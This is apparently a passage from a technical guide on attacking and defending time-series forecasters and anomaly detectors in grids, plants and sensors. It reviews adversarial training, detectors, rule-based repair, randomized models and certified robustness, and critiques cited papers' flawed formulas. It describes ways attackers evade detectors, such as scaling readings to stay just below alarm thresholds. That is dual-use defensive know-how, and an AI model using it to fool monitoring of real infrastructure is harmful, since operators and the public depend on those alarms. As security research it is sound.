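If the true level peaks at 146 cm without an attack and at 153 cm with one, the margin falls from 4 to −3.

"Always" takes the smallest margin over the period because one bad moment breaks the rule. "Eventually" takes the largest because one good moment satisfies it. A second rule could require the inflow $q$ to drop below 1 liter a minute within five minutes whenever the level exceeds 140 cm:

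$$\rho = \min_{t}\ \max\Big(140 - h_t,\ \max_{t \le s \le t+5}(1 - q_s)\Big)$$

At each moment, this margin is positive if the level is below 140 cm or if the inflow drops in time. The formula compares centimeters with liters per minute, so the tester should first divide each by a sensible scale. Otherwise the choice of units can affect which part of the rule the search targets.

An attack can minimize $\rho$ instead of maximizing forecast error, and the system fails the test if $\rho$ drops below zero. This requires a simulator or a physical testbed, because recorded data can't respond to the attack. A false level reading changes what the pump does, which changes the true level and therefore all later readings. Simulated results are only as reliable as the simulator. If the simulated pump shuts off instantly but the real one takes thirty seconds, a small positive $\rho$ may not show that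 the real system is safe.

The margin also doesn't measure how long a violation lasts. A level 3 cm above the rim for one minute gets the same score as a level 3 cm above it for an hour. The operators would learn more about the damage from the volume of water spilled or the minutes spent outside the limit.

### When nobody knows the costs

Costs are harder to measure than forecast errors. Nobody knows exactly what an hour without electricity costs a city, and the $10,000 in the grid example could be wrong by a wide margin. A tester who is free to choose the costs can also make almost any model look good.

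Squared error is also a cost model, so it has the same problem. It assumes that a forecast that is too high is as harmful as one that is too low by the same amount, and that a 30 MW error is always 2.25 times as bad as a 20 MW one. In the invented grid, a forecast that was 30 MW too low was 26 times as harmful as one that was 20 MW too low. A rough cost model that correctly identifies which direction of error is more harmful is more useful to an operator than an exact calculation of squared error.

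Some conclusions also hold for any reasonable cost of lost power. If that cost is anywhere between $2,000 and $20,000 per megawatt-hour, the 30 MW under-forecast costs between $24,000 and $204,000, while the over-forecast still costs $600, so the operator should worry about under-forecasts across the whole range.

Other conclusions depend on the exact price of a lost megawatt-hour. Suppose that, under the same attack, model A forecasts 30 MW too low for one hour a year and model B forecasts 20 MW too low for twenty hours. The reserve covers all of model B's shortfalls, at a cost of $80,000 a year. Model A costs $4,000 plus the price of ten lost megawatt-hours, so it is cheaper only if a lost megawatt-hour costs less than $7,600. Since the plausible range includes $7,600, the tester can't determine which model is better and should report the break-even price and leave the choice to the operator.

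Testers who set the costs before running the attack will be much less tempted to adjust them afterwards. They can also publish the physical consequences alongside the dollar figures, such as megawatt-hours not supplied, liters spilled, or minutes with dangerously low glucose, so that readers can apply their own prices. The cost of a false hurricane warning depends on how many people evacuate and whether they believe the next warning, so the number of false warnings triggered may be the only figure worth reporting.

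## Choosing defences and counting what they cost

Once a tester has measured the harm an attack can do, the system's owner has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Blocking the attacker's access to the readings comes first, because it works with any model. If that access has to stay open, the owner can train the model on attacks, add a detector, repair suspect inputs or vary the model at random.

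### Blocking the route

A message authentication code lets the receiving software detect readings that an attacker has altered on the network. The sensor and the receiver share a secret key. For each reading, the sensor uses the key to compute a short code from the value, its own identity and a counter, then sends the code with the reading. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. An attacker without the key can't compute a valid code for a false value, and the receiver can use the counter to recognise old messages that are sent again.

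A valid code proves only that the reading hasn't changed since the code was computed. An attacker can still produce a false reading with a valid code by holding a lighter to the thermometer or taking over the controller that stores the key. Checking codes doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. The main cost is equipment, because many older industrial devices can't store a key or do the calculation. An owner who can't replace them all can start with the meters whose readings determine the others. At the three-meter junction described earlier, if two meters are authenticated, any false reading that an attacker on the network sends for the third won't balance with them.

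Redundant sensors also help against physical interference. If two thermometers disagree, the software can't tell which is wrong, but with three it can use the reading that two of them share. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, cite the general condition: if an attacker controls any $M$ of $N$ sensors and nobody knows which, every set of $N-2M$ sensors must be enough to determine the state of the plant. For example, if an attacker controls two of four thermometers in a cold store, two might read 4 °C and two 8 °C, and either pair could be false. A fifth thermometer would give the correct reading a majority.

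Guarding against two false thermometers therefore takes five in total, and they must be hard to attack together. Five thermometers on one cable, or within reach of one heater, give little more protection than one.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it learns. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

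The inner problem is the attack from the first section, a search within the perturbation set $S$. The outer problem adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. Training alternates between the two. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to each training step, so training takes roughly ten times as long, but the finished model runs as fast as one trained normally.

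The model learns to resist only the changes that $S$ contains, as with the CERN network, which its developers fine-tuned on the noise they expected in the beam. In *LOGIC-DIFF*, An, Stankovic and Ma (2026) measured the effect of a wrong $S$ by training forecasters of traffic and air quality in Los Angeles on one kind of false data and testing them on another. In a dropout, a sensor reports zeros for several hours. In a replay, genuine readings from earlier in the window overwrite its second half.

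| Test | Squared error, no defence | Squared error, best model trained on the other fault |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.54 | about 0.58 |
| Dropout | 0.47 | about 0.50 |

(The figures in the last column are derived from percentages in the paper.) Training on the wrong fault was worse than not training on faults at all. One likely reason is that a dropout can be recognised by its values, whereas a replay consists of genuine values at the wrong time, so learning to discount zeros teaches a model nothing about replays.

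*Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) introduces RO-TS, a method for training models to withstand changes in timing. It measures the size of a perturbation with a global alignment kernel, which resembles dynamic time warping (DTW) but adds up the similarity over every alignment of two series instead of keeping only the best one. Computing the full sum at each step would be slow, so RO-TS estimates it with a running average as training proceeds. The team reported that RO-TS produced more robust classifiers than image-style adversarial training did. However, it probably shares DTW's weakness with early heartbeats, because a model that learns to overlook shifts in timing may miss them.

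### Training against whatever the detector misses

An attacker who wants to stay hidden must avoid triggering the installation's alarms, and a norm budget describes this limit poorly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) therefore trained a forecaster against every perturbation that leaves the detector's alarm rate unchanged. The forecaster, Spacetime, is a state-space model, which updates an internal state with each new reading. It predicted one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hours.

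An autoencoder, which flags windows that it can't reproduce accurately, gave four or five false alarms a month. A second detector, which raised an alarm when the forecast error over 12 hours was too large, gave two or three a year. For comparison, a model was trained against attacks with an ordinary cap on their size.

| Training against | L2 size of the attack | Average error under attack (kW) | Error per unit of attack |
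|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the autoencoder misses | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
| Attacks the forecast-error detector misses | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |
| Attacks below a cap | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |

The paper's main claim is that detector-limited training cut adversarial error by up to 10%. That figure refers to error per unit of attack, which fell from 0.39 to 0.35. The actual error was 46% higher, because the autoencoder let much larger attacks through. Error per unit would be a fair measure if attackers had a fixed budget, but the paper argues that attackers are limited by the detector instead.

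By that argument, the forecast-error detector was the better choice. It allowed less than half as much error as the autoencoder and raised far fewer false alarms. The error is limited almost by definition, since the detector's threshold of 400 on the L2 norm of 12 hourly errors caps the average error at $400/\sqrt{12}$, or about 115 kW. Its drawback is delay, because it can't check a forecast until the outcome arrives, and by then the operator may have acted on the forecast.

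The electricity results don't include the untrained forecaster's error under attack, but the results on three other datasets do. Training reduced error under attack by 5% on road traffic, 16% on river flow and 3% on daily births. On river flow, error without an attack also fell, by 31%, so the forecaster had mainly become more accurate. The attack added 1.4 units of error before training and 2.8 afterwards. On births, too, nearly all of the improvement also occurred without an attack. Only the traffic forecaster became clearly more resistant, and its error without an attack rose by 6%.

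Anand and Pappas also derived a safeguard that takes less computation. At each step, a state-space model multiplies its internal state by a matrix, and a perturbation can grow along with the state. A perturbation that grows by 5% a step is 60 times as large after 84 steps, while one that shrinks by 5% a step falls to about 1% of its original size. The owner can check this growth factor after training, which adds no computation when the model runs. The supporting experiment used only a simple linear predictor of a noisy sine wave, so the rule still needs testing on real forecasters.

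### Weak attacks flatter a defence

The same paper tested an attack that uses no gradients and needs no access to the forecaster. It multiplies every reading in the window by the same factor. A forecaster that behaves almost linearly will raise its forecast in proportion, so the attacker can choose the factor that keeps the forecast error just below the alarm threshold. If the true values for the next 12 hours have an L2 norm of 4,000 and the threshold is 400, the attacker raises every reading by slightly less than 10%. (The calculation uses the true future values, which a live attacker would have to estimate.)

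The simple scaling attack did at least 33% more damage than PGD with a small step size. On the births data, the forecaster's average error was 379.1 without an attack, 379.5 under small-step PGD and 922.4 under scaling. Testing only with small-step PGD would have made this forecaster look almost perfectly robust. On the electricity data, PGD with a larger step did about as much damage as scaling, so the comparison doesn't show that gradient attacks are weak in general.

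The choice of attack can also mislead an owner deciding which model to buy. Zhang and colleagues found that size made no consistent difference to how vulnerable forecasting foundation models were to black-box attacks, but larger versions were usually more vulnerable to PGD. Testing with PGD alone might therefore suggest buying a small model.

### What a detector costs in false alarms

A detector leaves the forecasts unchanged and uses up the operators' attention instead. The number of false alarms depends on how often the detector makes a decision:

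| False-positive rate | One decision an hour | One decision a second | Fifty decisions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | one every 4 days | 864 a day | 43,200 a day |
| 0.1% | one every 6 weeks | 86 a day | 4,320 a day |
| 0.001% | one every 11 years | about 1 a day | 43 a day |

At one decision a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If a real attack happens once a year, operators will see some 31,500 false alarms for each one, and they will probably have switched the detector off long before the attack. Limiting false alarms to one a month would require a rate of about one in 2.6 million.

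Raising the alarm only after three positive decisions in a row delays it by two seconds. How many false alarms this removes depends on whether false positives are independent, and with a sliding window they aren't. If they were, the rule would reduce 86 false alarms a day to one every 32 years. But a single odd reading stays in a 600-reading window for ten minutes and may trigger the detector the whole time, in which case the rule would remove none of the resulting false alarms. The owner should therefore count separate incidents on recordings of normal operation before relying on any such rule.

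To interpret a published false-alarm count, readers also need to know how often the detector makes a decision. The autoencoder raised four or five false alarms a month on hourly electricity data, or about 0.6% of its decisions. At the same rate, a detector on a pump that reports every second would raise more than 500 false alarms a day.

### A foundation model as a second detector

An attacker who knows the physical model behind a plant's detector can evade it, as in the power grid. Anand and colleagues added a second detector based on TimesFM, the forecasting foundation model from the previous section. TimesFM predicts each sensor's next reading from its recent history. The detector combines the prediction errors from all sensors into one score, weighted by how much the errors vary in normal operation, and raises an alarm if the score is too high. The detector needs only a short clean recording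 to set the weights, with no equations for the plant or training on the plant's data.

The team first simulated a weight on a spring with three sensors. In normal operation, the TimesFM detector gave false alarms 0.5% of the time. The physics-based detector gave them 2.8% of the time, although the team had set it for 0.5%. When the attacker replayed recorded readings from every sensor, the physics-based detector raised alarms for only three time steps. The TimesFM detector took about 20 steps to respond, then raised alarms continuously. It also caught attacks designed to evade the physics-based detector, both on the spring and on a simulated power grid with 14 nodes.

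The grid simulation takes 50 sets of 34 readings each second. A live version would have 20 milliseconds to forecast all 34 values, but the paper reports no computing times. The table above shows that two detectors with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be unusable at that sampling rate.

After an alarm, the software can replace the suspect readings with TimesFM's forecasts. On the spring, this gave a better estimate of the true state even when the attacker controlled the only sensor. The spring was an ideal case because nothing disturbed it, so its past determined its future. If a valve jammed in a real plant during the attack, the forecasts would continue the old pattern and hide the fault from the operators.

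### Repairing readings with logical rules

An and colleagues' method, LogiC-Diff, builds such repairs into the forecaster using rules written in signal temporal logic, the language introduced earlier for safety limits. A rule might set a range for one sensor, limit how fast its average can change, or require one sensor to respond within a certain time when another rises.

The method first moves the incoming readings to the nearest values that satisfy the rules. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove added noise, then produces its own cleaned version of the readings, using the rule-abiding version as a guide. The software blends the two versions, makes a forecast from the result, and repairs the forecast in the same way. On the Los Angeles data, the average squared errors were:

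| Attack | No defence | Better of two adversarially trained models | LogiC-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 0.172 | 0.155 |
| Bias added to readings | 0.197 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Dropout | 0.469 | 0.484 | 0.246 |
| Replay | 0.538 | 0.438 | 0.207 |
| PGD with adaptive steps | 0.325 | 0.226 | 0.197 |

LogiC-Diff barely reduced accuracy on unperturbed data, while adversarial training raised the error by 12%. LogiC-Diff helped most against dropouts and replays, which break patterns over time. When the input repair step ran without rules, the error under dropouts rose from 0.246 to 0.496, so the diffusion model alone gave no protection against dropouts. Missing or loose rules did little harm, but rules that were too tight or contradicted one another noticeably worsened the forecasts.

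Skipping the diffusion model and just moving each finished forecast to the nearest one that satisfies the rules might do nearly as well. The paper reports inconsistent errors for this simpler design against PGD. The text gives 0.322, about the same as no defence, while the table gives 0.225, about the same as adversarial training. The simpler design is easy to build, so it is worth trying first.

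Any automatic repair may remove a real emergency from the data. When a road closes after a crash, traffic flow falls to nearly zero, and a rule learned from ordinary days may treat the true readings as an attack. An and colleagues could have tested this with their second dataset, from drone flights, which includes real engine and control failures. But they set aside the 840 test windows recorded at or after the start of a failure and attacked only normal flight data, so it is unknown whether LogiC-Diff would preserve the signs of a failing engine or smooth them out.

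### Changing the model at random

A moving-target defence keeps a pool of slightly different models and picks some of them at random for each forecast, so an attacker can't tune a perturbation to one fixed model. *MorphStrata* (Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) copies one trained forecaster, adds random noise to a single part of each copy, such as its attention layers, and then trains the copies on attacked data. An older method, Morphence, adds the noise to the whole model.

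On household energy data, the iterative attack BIM raised the undefended model's error to 3.86. The MorphStrata pool's error under the same attack was 98% lower, at 0.079, and the pool with noise throughout matched it. On weather data under FGSM, MorphStrata had an error of 0.303, which was worse than the 0.159 with no defence, while the older kind of pool had an error of 0.072.

It is unclear how much of the 98% comes from randomness. The undefended model was trained only on clean data, whereas every copy in the pool was trained on attacks, and the study didn't test a single model with the same training as the pool. The pool's error barely changed, from 0.078 with a budget of 0.1 to 0.079 with a budget of 0.5, which is half the full range of the data. This suggests that the attack's search was failing or that the forecaster largely ignores its input. The FGSM tests were weaker still. They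 added random noise up to the budget and then took one gradient step of 0.02, whatever the budget, so at 0.5 they mostly measured resistance to random noise.

Preparing the pool of models took between 6 and 91 times as long as training one model. For household energy, the time rose from under two minutes to more than two and a half hours. Each forecast also requires running several models, and the study didn't measure how much delay this adds.

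Choosing a model at random gives little protection when the models in the pool are similar. The bearing alarm from the first section has weights (−2, −1, 1, 1, 3) and gives the failing bearing a score of 1.0. Suppose the pool also contains an alarm with weights (−1, −2, 1, 2, 2) and a constant of −1.5, which also gives this bearing a score of 1.0. Raising the first two readings by 0.15 and lowering the other three by 0.15 reduces both scores to −0.2 and silences both alarms, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the software will pick.

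### Attackers who know about the defence

Most defences look good against an attack designed for a system without them. A real attacker may learn about the defence from published papers or discover it by probing the system, so the test should let the attacker adapt. If the defence has a detector, the attack must search for perturbations that the detector accepts. If the defence picks models at random from a pool, the attack should average over the pool, as expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over room echoes. If a repair step has no usable gradient, the attack can calculate one from a smooth approximation of the step and still run the real step to check the result.

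Adversarial training on its own has no extra component to conceal, so any white-box attack on the finished model is already an informed one. The tester still has to try changes outside the training set. The other studies varied in how much the attacker knew:

| Study | What the attacker knew about the defence |
|---|---|
| Anand and Pappas | The forecaster, the detector and its threshold |
| Anand and colleagues | Nothing about the second detector in the main tests; in one small test, its response to queries |
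| An and colleagues | The whole system, including the rules |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | No adaptive attack, which they left to future work |

The test of the TimesFM detector used only one sensor and ten trials. An attack designed only to evade the physics-based detector shifted the estimated state by 0.637. When the attacker had to evade both detectors, the shift fell to 0.007. This is encouraging, but the attacker had only 20 rounds of trial and error. A longer search might still succeed, since Jia's group got past the SWaT rule checkers knowing only whether the checkers accepted each attempt.

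LogiC-Diff had the most thorough test. Under an attack that kept its perturbations within the rules, LogiC-Diff's error was 0.201, compared with 0.230 for the best alternative. Under another attack, which approximated the repair step and averaged gradients over 20 random runs, the errors were 0.238 and 0.282, respectively.

In these tests, however, the repair step had information that a working system would lack, because An and colleagues set its limits for each window from the unaltered version of that window. Suppose traffic really ranged from 40 to 60 vehicles a minute and the attacker reported 90. The repair step's upper limit would already be 60, so it could cut the false reading back to 60. A live system would receive only the 90 and have to rely on limits from earlier days, when 90 may have been normal. An owner considering LogiC-Diff should repeat the informed attacks with limits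 set entirely from past data.

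## Proving robustness within a stated limit

Fink and colleagues call their robust accuracy for the CERN network optimistic, because a stronger attack could only lower it. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the output, so the share of certified windows is a lower bound on the share that are robust. If a tester certifies 60% of windows and successfully attacks another 20%, the robust share is between 60% and 80%.

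Belkhouja and Doppa distinguish exact methods, which determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or give no answer. Exact methods are too slow for large networks. For time series, researchers have mostly adapted randomized smoothing, a conservative method that works with any model because it only requires running the model.

### Adding noise and counting votes

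Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed the standard version for classifiers, which *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) summarizes. In practice it has five steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading in the window.
2. Run the model on the noisy copy and record the label.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000, and output the most common label.
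4. Use the counts to calculate a lower limit $\underline{p}$ on the probability of that label, at a chosen level of confidence.
5. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, certify the label for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1.

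The proof works because the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby inputs mostly overlap, so a small perturbation can only slightly reduce the probability that a noisy copy receives a given label. This probability falls fastest when the boundary between labels is a flat plane at right angles to the perturbation. If it starts at $\Phi(t)$, moving a distance $r$ towards that plane reduces it to $\Phi(t - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $r$ reaches $t\sigma$.

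The bearing alarm from the first section has a flat boundary. Its weights, (−2, −1, 1, 1, 3), have an L2 norm of 4 and its score is 1.0, so the smallest perturbation that silences it has a norm of 1.0/4 = 0.25. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm sounds on 84% of noisy copies. The formula then gives a radius of 0.25, exactly the norm of that smallest perturbation. The PGD perturbation that silenced the alarm was larger, with a norm of 0.34.

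A tester has to estimate the 84% from a sample. If 841 of 1,000 copies set off the alarm, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.80 and the radius falls to 0.21. With 100,000 copies and the same alarm rate, the radius would be 0.246. The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies set off the alarm, the lower limit is $0.001^{1/1000} = 0.993$, so the radius can't exceed $2.46\sigma$.

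The certificate applies to the smoothed model, so the owner has to use that model in operation and do the extra runs for each decision. A heart monitor that makes a decision after each of its 300 readings a second would need 300,000 runs a second. The confidence level applies to each certificate separately. At one decision a second and 99.9% confidence, as many as 86 certificates a day could be wrong on average. Reducing the chance of error to one in 100,000 would bring this below one a day and lower the maximum radius only to about $2.28\sigma$.

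These radii are small for long windows. Gaussian noise over 600 readings has an L2 norm of about $24.5\sigma$, ten times the largest radius that 1,000 runs can certify. A perturbation at that radius, spread evenly over the window, moves each reading by only a tenth of $\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ extends the radius, but eventually the noise hides the signal and the votes split between classes.

Smoothing can also certify robustness under other distances. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) uses a version of smoothing from image research for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of a signal has to move and how far. The method represents a change as a list of amounts moved between positions, then applies an L1 certificate to that list.

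### A speed limit for forecasts

In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) limited how fast a forecast can change as its input changes, because a forecast has no label to preserve. Their model predicts a probability distribution for each future value. To smooth the forecast, they repeatedly add noise to the history and draw one possible future from the model. The collection of futures is the smoothed forecast. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) applies the same idea to models that forecast several series at once.

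Yoon's team compared forecasts using the Wasserstein distance, which for two distributions of a single value is the average gap between their quantiles. If an attack raises every quantile of a load forecast by 5 MW, the distance is 5 MW. For a very small perturbation, the distance per unit of L2 norm is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G(v))\big)\,dv$$

Here $G(v)$ is the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most $v$, and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. If the forecast is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the integral equals $s$ and the limit is $s/\sigma$. For example, if a load forecast has a standard deviation of 30 MW and the smoothing noise has one of 10 MW, the limit is 3. An error of 0.1 MW added to each of 100 readings has an L2 norm of 1 MW, so it can shift the quantiles by about 3 MW on average.

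The owner still has to decide whether a shift of 3 MW in either direction matters. The limit is also looser for uncertain forecasts. Yoon and colleagues prove that a finite limit also holds for larger perturbations if extreme forecasts are unlikely enough. Calculating that limit requires a bound on how unlikely they are.

Their main experiments measured errors under attack instead of the size of these limits. They tested DeepAR, a forecaster that predicts one step at a time, on datasets that included exchange rates, road traffic and electricity use. Smoothing usually reduced the error under moderate and strong attacks but sometimes slightly increased it under weak ones. Training on noisy data helped at every attack strength and often improved accuracy without an attack as well. Combining the two methods often worked best against strong attacks, though only smoothing comes with a proof.

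The same paper gives a second guarantee, for forecasts that should stay consistent when a new reading arrives. In the experiments, the new reading ranged from one tenth to ten times its true value, and smoothing often made the forecasts change less. This is useful if the reading is false, but if a power station has really shut down, the forecast should change.

### Certificates for summary statistics

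Belkhouja and Doppa designed the TSA-STAT attack, which keeps statistics such as the mean close to their original values, and derived a robustness certificate for changes in the channel means. They run the classifier on the series with two kinds of noise, one centered on zero and one with a constant shift added to each channel. If the most common label is the same in both cases, they calculate a limit $\delta$ from the probabilities of the two most common labels. They claim that every series whose channel means are within $\delta$ of the original's receives the same label.

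The proof supports a much narrower claim. It compares noise with and without a constant shift, so it covers a series that moves up or down as a whole, as happens when a sensor is badly calibrated, but not every series with a similar mean. For example, the reversed bearing readings have the same mean as the originals, so they are within any $\delta$, but with smoothing noise of 0.25 the alarm would sound on only 0.3% of noisy copies instead of 84%.

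The printed formula also wrongly multiplies by the noise covariance instead of its inverse, which the standard result for Gaussian distributions requires. With one channel, $\delta$ should grow with the noise, but under the printed formula it shrinks. For a noise variance of 0.1, the resulting limit is ten times too large. The paper reports that about 28% of its phone-accelerometer recordings tolerate a shift of 1 or more in the mean, but that figure is unreliable if the software uses the printed formula. The calculation also treats label frequencies from a few thousand runs as exact probabilities, so the result has no stated confidence level.

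To certify a model against calibration errors, a tester can use ordinary smoothing but add one random offset to the whole window instead of separate noise to each reading. The noise then has a single dimension, and the radius formula applies directly to the offset. If the random offset has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and all 1,000 runs agree, the certificate covers a calibration error of up to 1.23 degrees, however long the window is.

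### From an L2 radius to time warping

*Fortifying Time Series* adapts smoothing to anomaly detectors and to dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that stretches time before comparing two series. The method compares the alarm threshold with a percentile of the anomaly scores on noisy copies of the input, by default the median. It doesn't use the average because anomaly scores have no upper limit, so a few huge ones could dominate it.

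If a perturbation has an L2 norm of at most $r$, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy scores:

$$\underline{p} = \Phi(-r/\sigma), \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi(r/\sigma)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, the relevant percentiles are the 16th and 84th. No perturbation of size $r$ can cause a false alarm if the 84th percentile is below the threshold, or hide the anomaly if the 16th is above it. To be 99.9% confident of not underestimating the 84th percentile, the method uses roughly the 877th lowest of 1,000 scores instead of the 841st. The L2 radius is the largest $r$ for which the relevant percentile stays on the correct side of the threshold.

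The next step converts $r$ into a DTW limit. DTW here is the square root of the summed squared mismatches along the best alignment, and a reading can match only readings up to $w$ steps away. The Keogh lower bound gives a quick underestimate of this distance. It draws an envelope around the original series:

$$U_i = \max(x_{i-w},\ldots,x_{i+w}), \qquad L_i = \min(x_{i-w},\ldots,x_{i+w})$$

Every original reading that the altered reading $x'_i$ can match lies between $L_i$ and $U_i$. If $x'_i$ is above $U_i$, the mismatch is at least $x'_i - U_i$, and if it is below $L_i$, the mismatch is at least $L_i - x'_i$. Squaring these minimum mismatches, adding them up and taking the square root gives a lower bound on the DTW distance.

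A series can stay inside the envelope and still be far from the original in L2 terms. The slack at each reading, and over the whole window, is

$$\Delta_i = \max(U_i - x_i,\ x_i - L_i), \qquad R = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$$

For the pulse (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) with $w = 1$, the slack is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) and $R$ is 1.73. The method can certify a DTW limit only if $r$ is larger than $R$. With 1,000 runs and $\sigma = 0.5$, $r$ is at most 1.23, so the method can't certify a DTW limit for this pulse. Sharp peaks are generally hard to certify because they make the envelope wide.

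When $r$ exceeds $R$, the paper gives the certified DTW radius as

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M$$

where $M$ is the largest single $\Delta_i$.

### An error in the radius

This formula is too generous. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that the cheapest way to leave the L2 limit is to use up all the slack and then push a single reading outside the envelope. Spreading the overshoot over many readings is cheaper. Let $d_i$ be the overshoot at reading $i$, so that $x'_i$ is at most $\Delta_i + d_i$ from $x_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

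$$\|x'-x\|_2 \le \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\Delta_i+d_i)^2} \le R + \|d\|_2$$

The two sides can be equal when the overshoots are proportional to the slack. A series outside the L2 limit may therefore have an overshoot of only $r - R$, and the argument proves only $e = r - R$.

Suppose a temperature rises by 0.025 degrees at each of 50 readings and $w$ is 4. Every $\Delta_i$ is 0.1, so $R$ is 0.71. If $r$ is 1.23, the published formula gives a DTW radius of 0.91, while $r - R$ is 0.52. (If every $\Delta_i$ were 0.2, $R$ would be 1.41 and neither formula would give a certificate.)

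Now suppose the sensor reads 0.175 degrees too high throughout. The L2 norm of this error is 1.24, just above the certified limit of 1.23. Matching each false reading with the true reading four steps later cancels most of the offset, so the DTW distance is at most 0.65, well within the published limit of 0.91. Yet the error could change the output of a detector that responds to the average temperature.

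Both formulas give a positive radius exactly when $r$ is larger than $R$, so the mistake doesn't affect the share of windows with a certificate. But it inflates the radii by up to $R/M$, which can reach about 7 in a window of 50 readings.

### Which detectors received certificates

The experiments covered three detectors and eight datasets, with windows of 50 readings, $w = 4$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1,000 noisy copies. Some of the results follow. The F1 score combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

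| Detector and dataset | F1 before smoothing | F1 after smoothing | Windows certified | Mean published radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COUTA, credit-card data | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.86% | 0.232 |
| DeepSVDDTS, WATER | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.46% | 0.189 |
| COUTA, server data | 0.675 | 0.624 | 77.99% | 0.083 |
| DeepSVDDTS, UCR-1 | 0.813 | 0.984 | 74.89% | 0.351 |
| COUTA, SMAP | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51.06% | 0.037 |
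| TimesNet, UCR-1 | 0.886 | 0.845 | 25.30% | 0.011 |
| TimesNet, SWAN | 0.770 | 0.773 | 10.56% | 0.013 |

The certified share ranged from about 11% to 99.9%, and the mean radius from about 0.01 to 0.35. Even a radius of 0.35, spread evenly over 50 readings of one channel, allows a change of only 0.05 per reading. But a certificate with any positive radius also covers changes that affect only timing, as long as they stay within the band, because their DTW distance is zero. For a sensor that reports once a second, the detector's output would stay the same if readings arrived up to four seconds late.

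The credit-card result shows that a high share of certified answers does not mean a detector is good. Smoothing nearly destroyed the COUTA detector's ability to find anomalies, but almost all of its answers were provably stable. A detector that never raised an alarm would be certifiable on every window. The paper also reports certified F1, a stricter measure that counts an anomaly as found only if the alarm is both correct and certified. On SMAP with $\sigma = 1$, COUTA had an ordinary F1 of 0.961 and a certified F1 of about 0.5 at a DTW limit of 0.2. The true certified F1 is probably lower because the radii are too large.

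Three of the largest reported DTW radii are between 2.2 and 2.4, but the DTW radius can't exceed the L2 radius, which is at most 1.23 with the stated settings. Either the settings differed for these results or the software has an error that the paper doesn't describe.

Longer windows were harder to certify. On the server data, the share of certified windows fell from 93% for windows of 10 readings to 41% for windows of 200, because slack accumulates over the window but the maximum L2 radius doesn't grow. For windows of 50 readings, widening the band from 2 to 10 steps reduced the share from 83% to 71%. More noise produced larger radii but eventually made detection worse. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 2 increased the mean radius on the server data from 0.083 to 0.456 and lowered the F1 score from 0.624 to 0.315.

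### Attacks beyond the guarantee

*Fortifying Time Series* also reports how COUTA performed under a DTW attack with a budget of 1.0:

| Dataset | F1, no smoothing | F1, L2-certified version | F1, DTW-certified version | Largest certified DTW radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 | 0.534 |
| Server data | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 | 0.386 |
| WATER | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 | 0.359 |
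| UCR-1 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 | 0.413 |

The last column comes from the main experiment. On every dataset, the attack's budget was at least about twice the largest certified radius, even when that radius was calculated with the inflated formula, so no certificate covered the full attack. The improvement is a measurement against one attack, like the measurements in the previous section.

The DTW formula can't have caused the improvement either, because the software calculates the radius after the detector has decided. The two smoothed versions must differ in other ways, such as taking a median and removing some of the added noise before scoring. This comparison therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that DTW guarantees are essential for an effective defense.

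### Why normalization defeats exact verifiers

An exact verifier analyzes the model's equations, without adding noise or taking votes, and either proves that a perturbation set is safe or finds an unsafe perturbation in it. Fink and colleagues mention two such tools, Marabou and αβ-CROWN, and an earlier project that verified a network for controlling a cooling tower at CERN. They didn't verify the crystal-alignment network, partly because its software normalizes every window separately.

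Many verifiers track the range of values that each quantity in the network can take. This works well for sums and simple thresholds, but normalization subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation that both depend on every reading. For example, if each reading in the window (2, 2, 2, 6) can change by up to 0.1, the last normalized value stays between 1.730 and 1.732. A verifier that tracks each range separately would get a range of 1.47 to 2.05, because it would combine the largest possible numerator with the smallest possible standard deviation, although no window has both. The network may well give a different label somewhere in that wider range, in which case the proof fails even if the model is robust.

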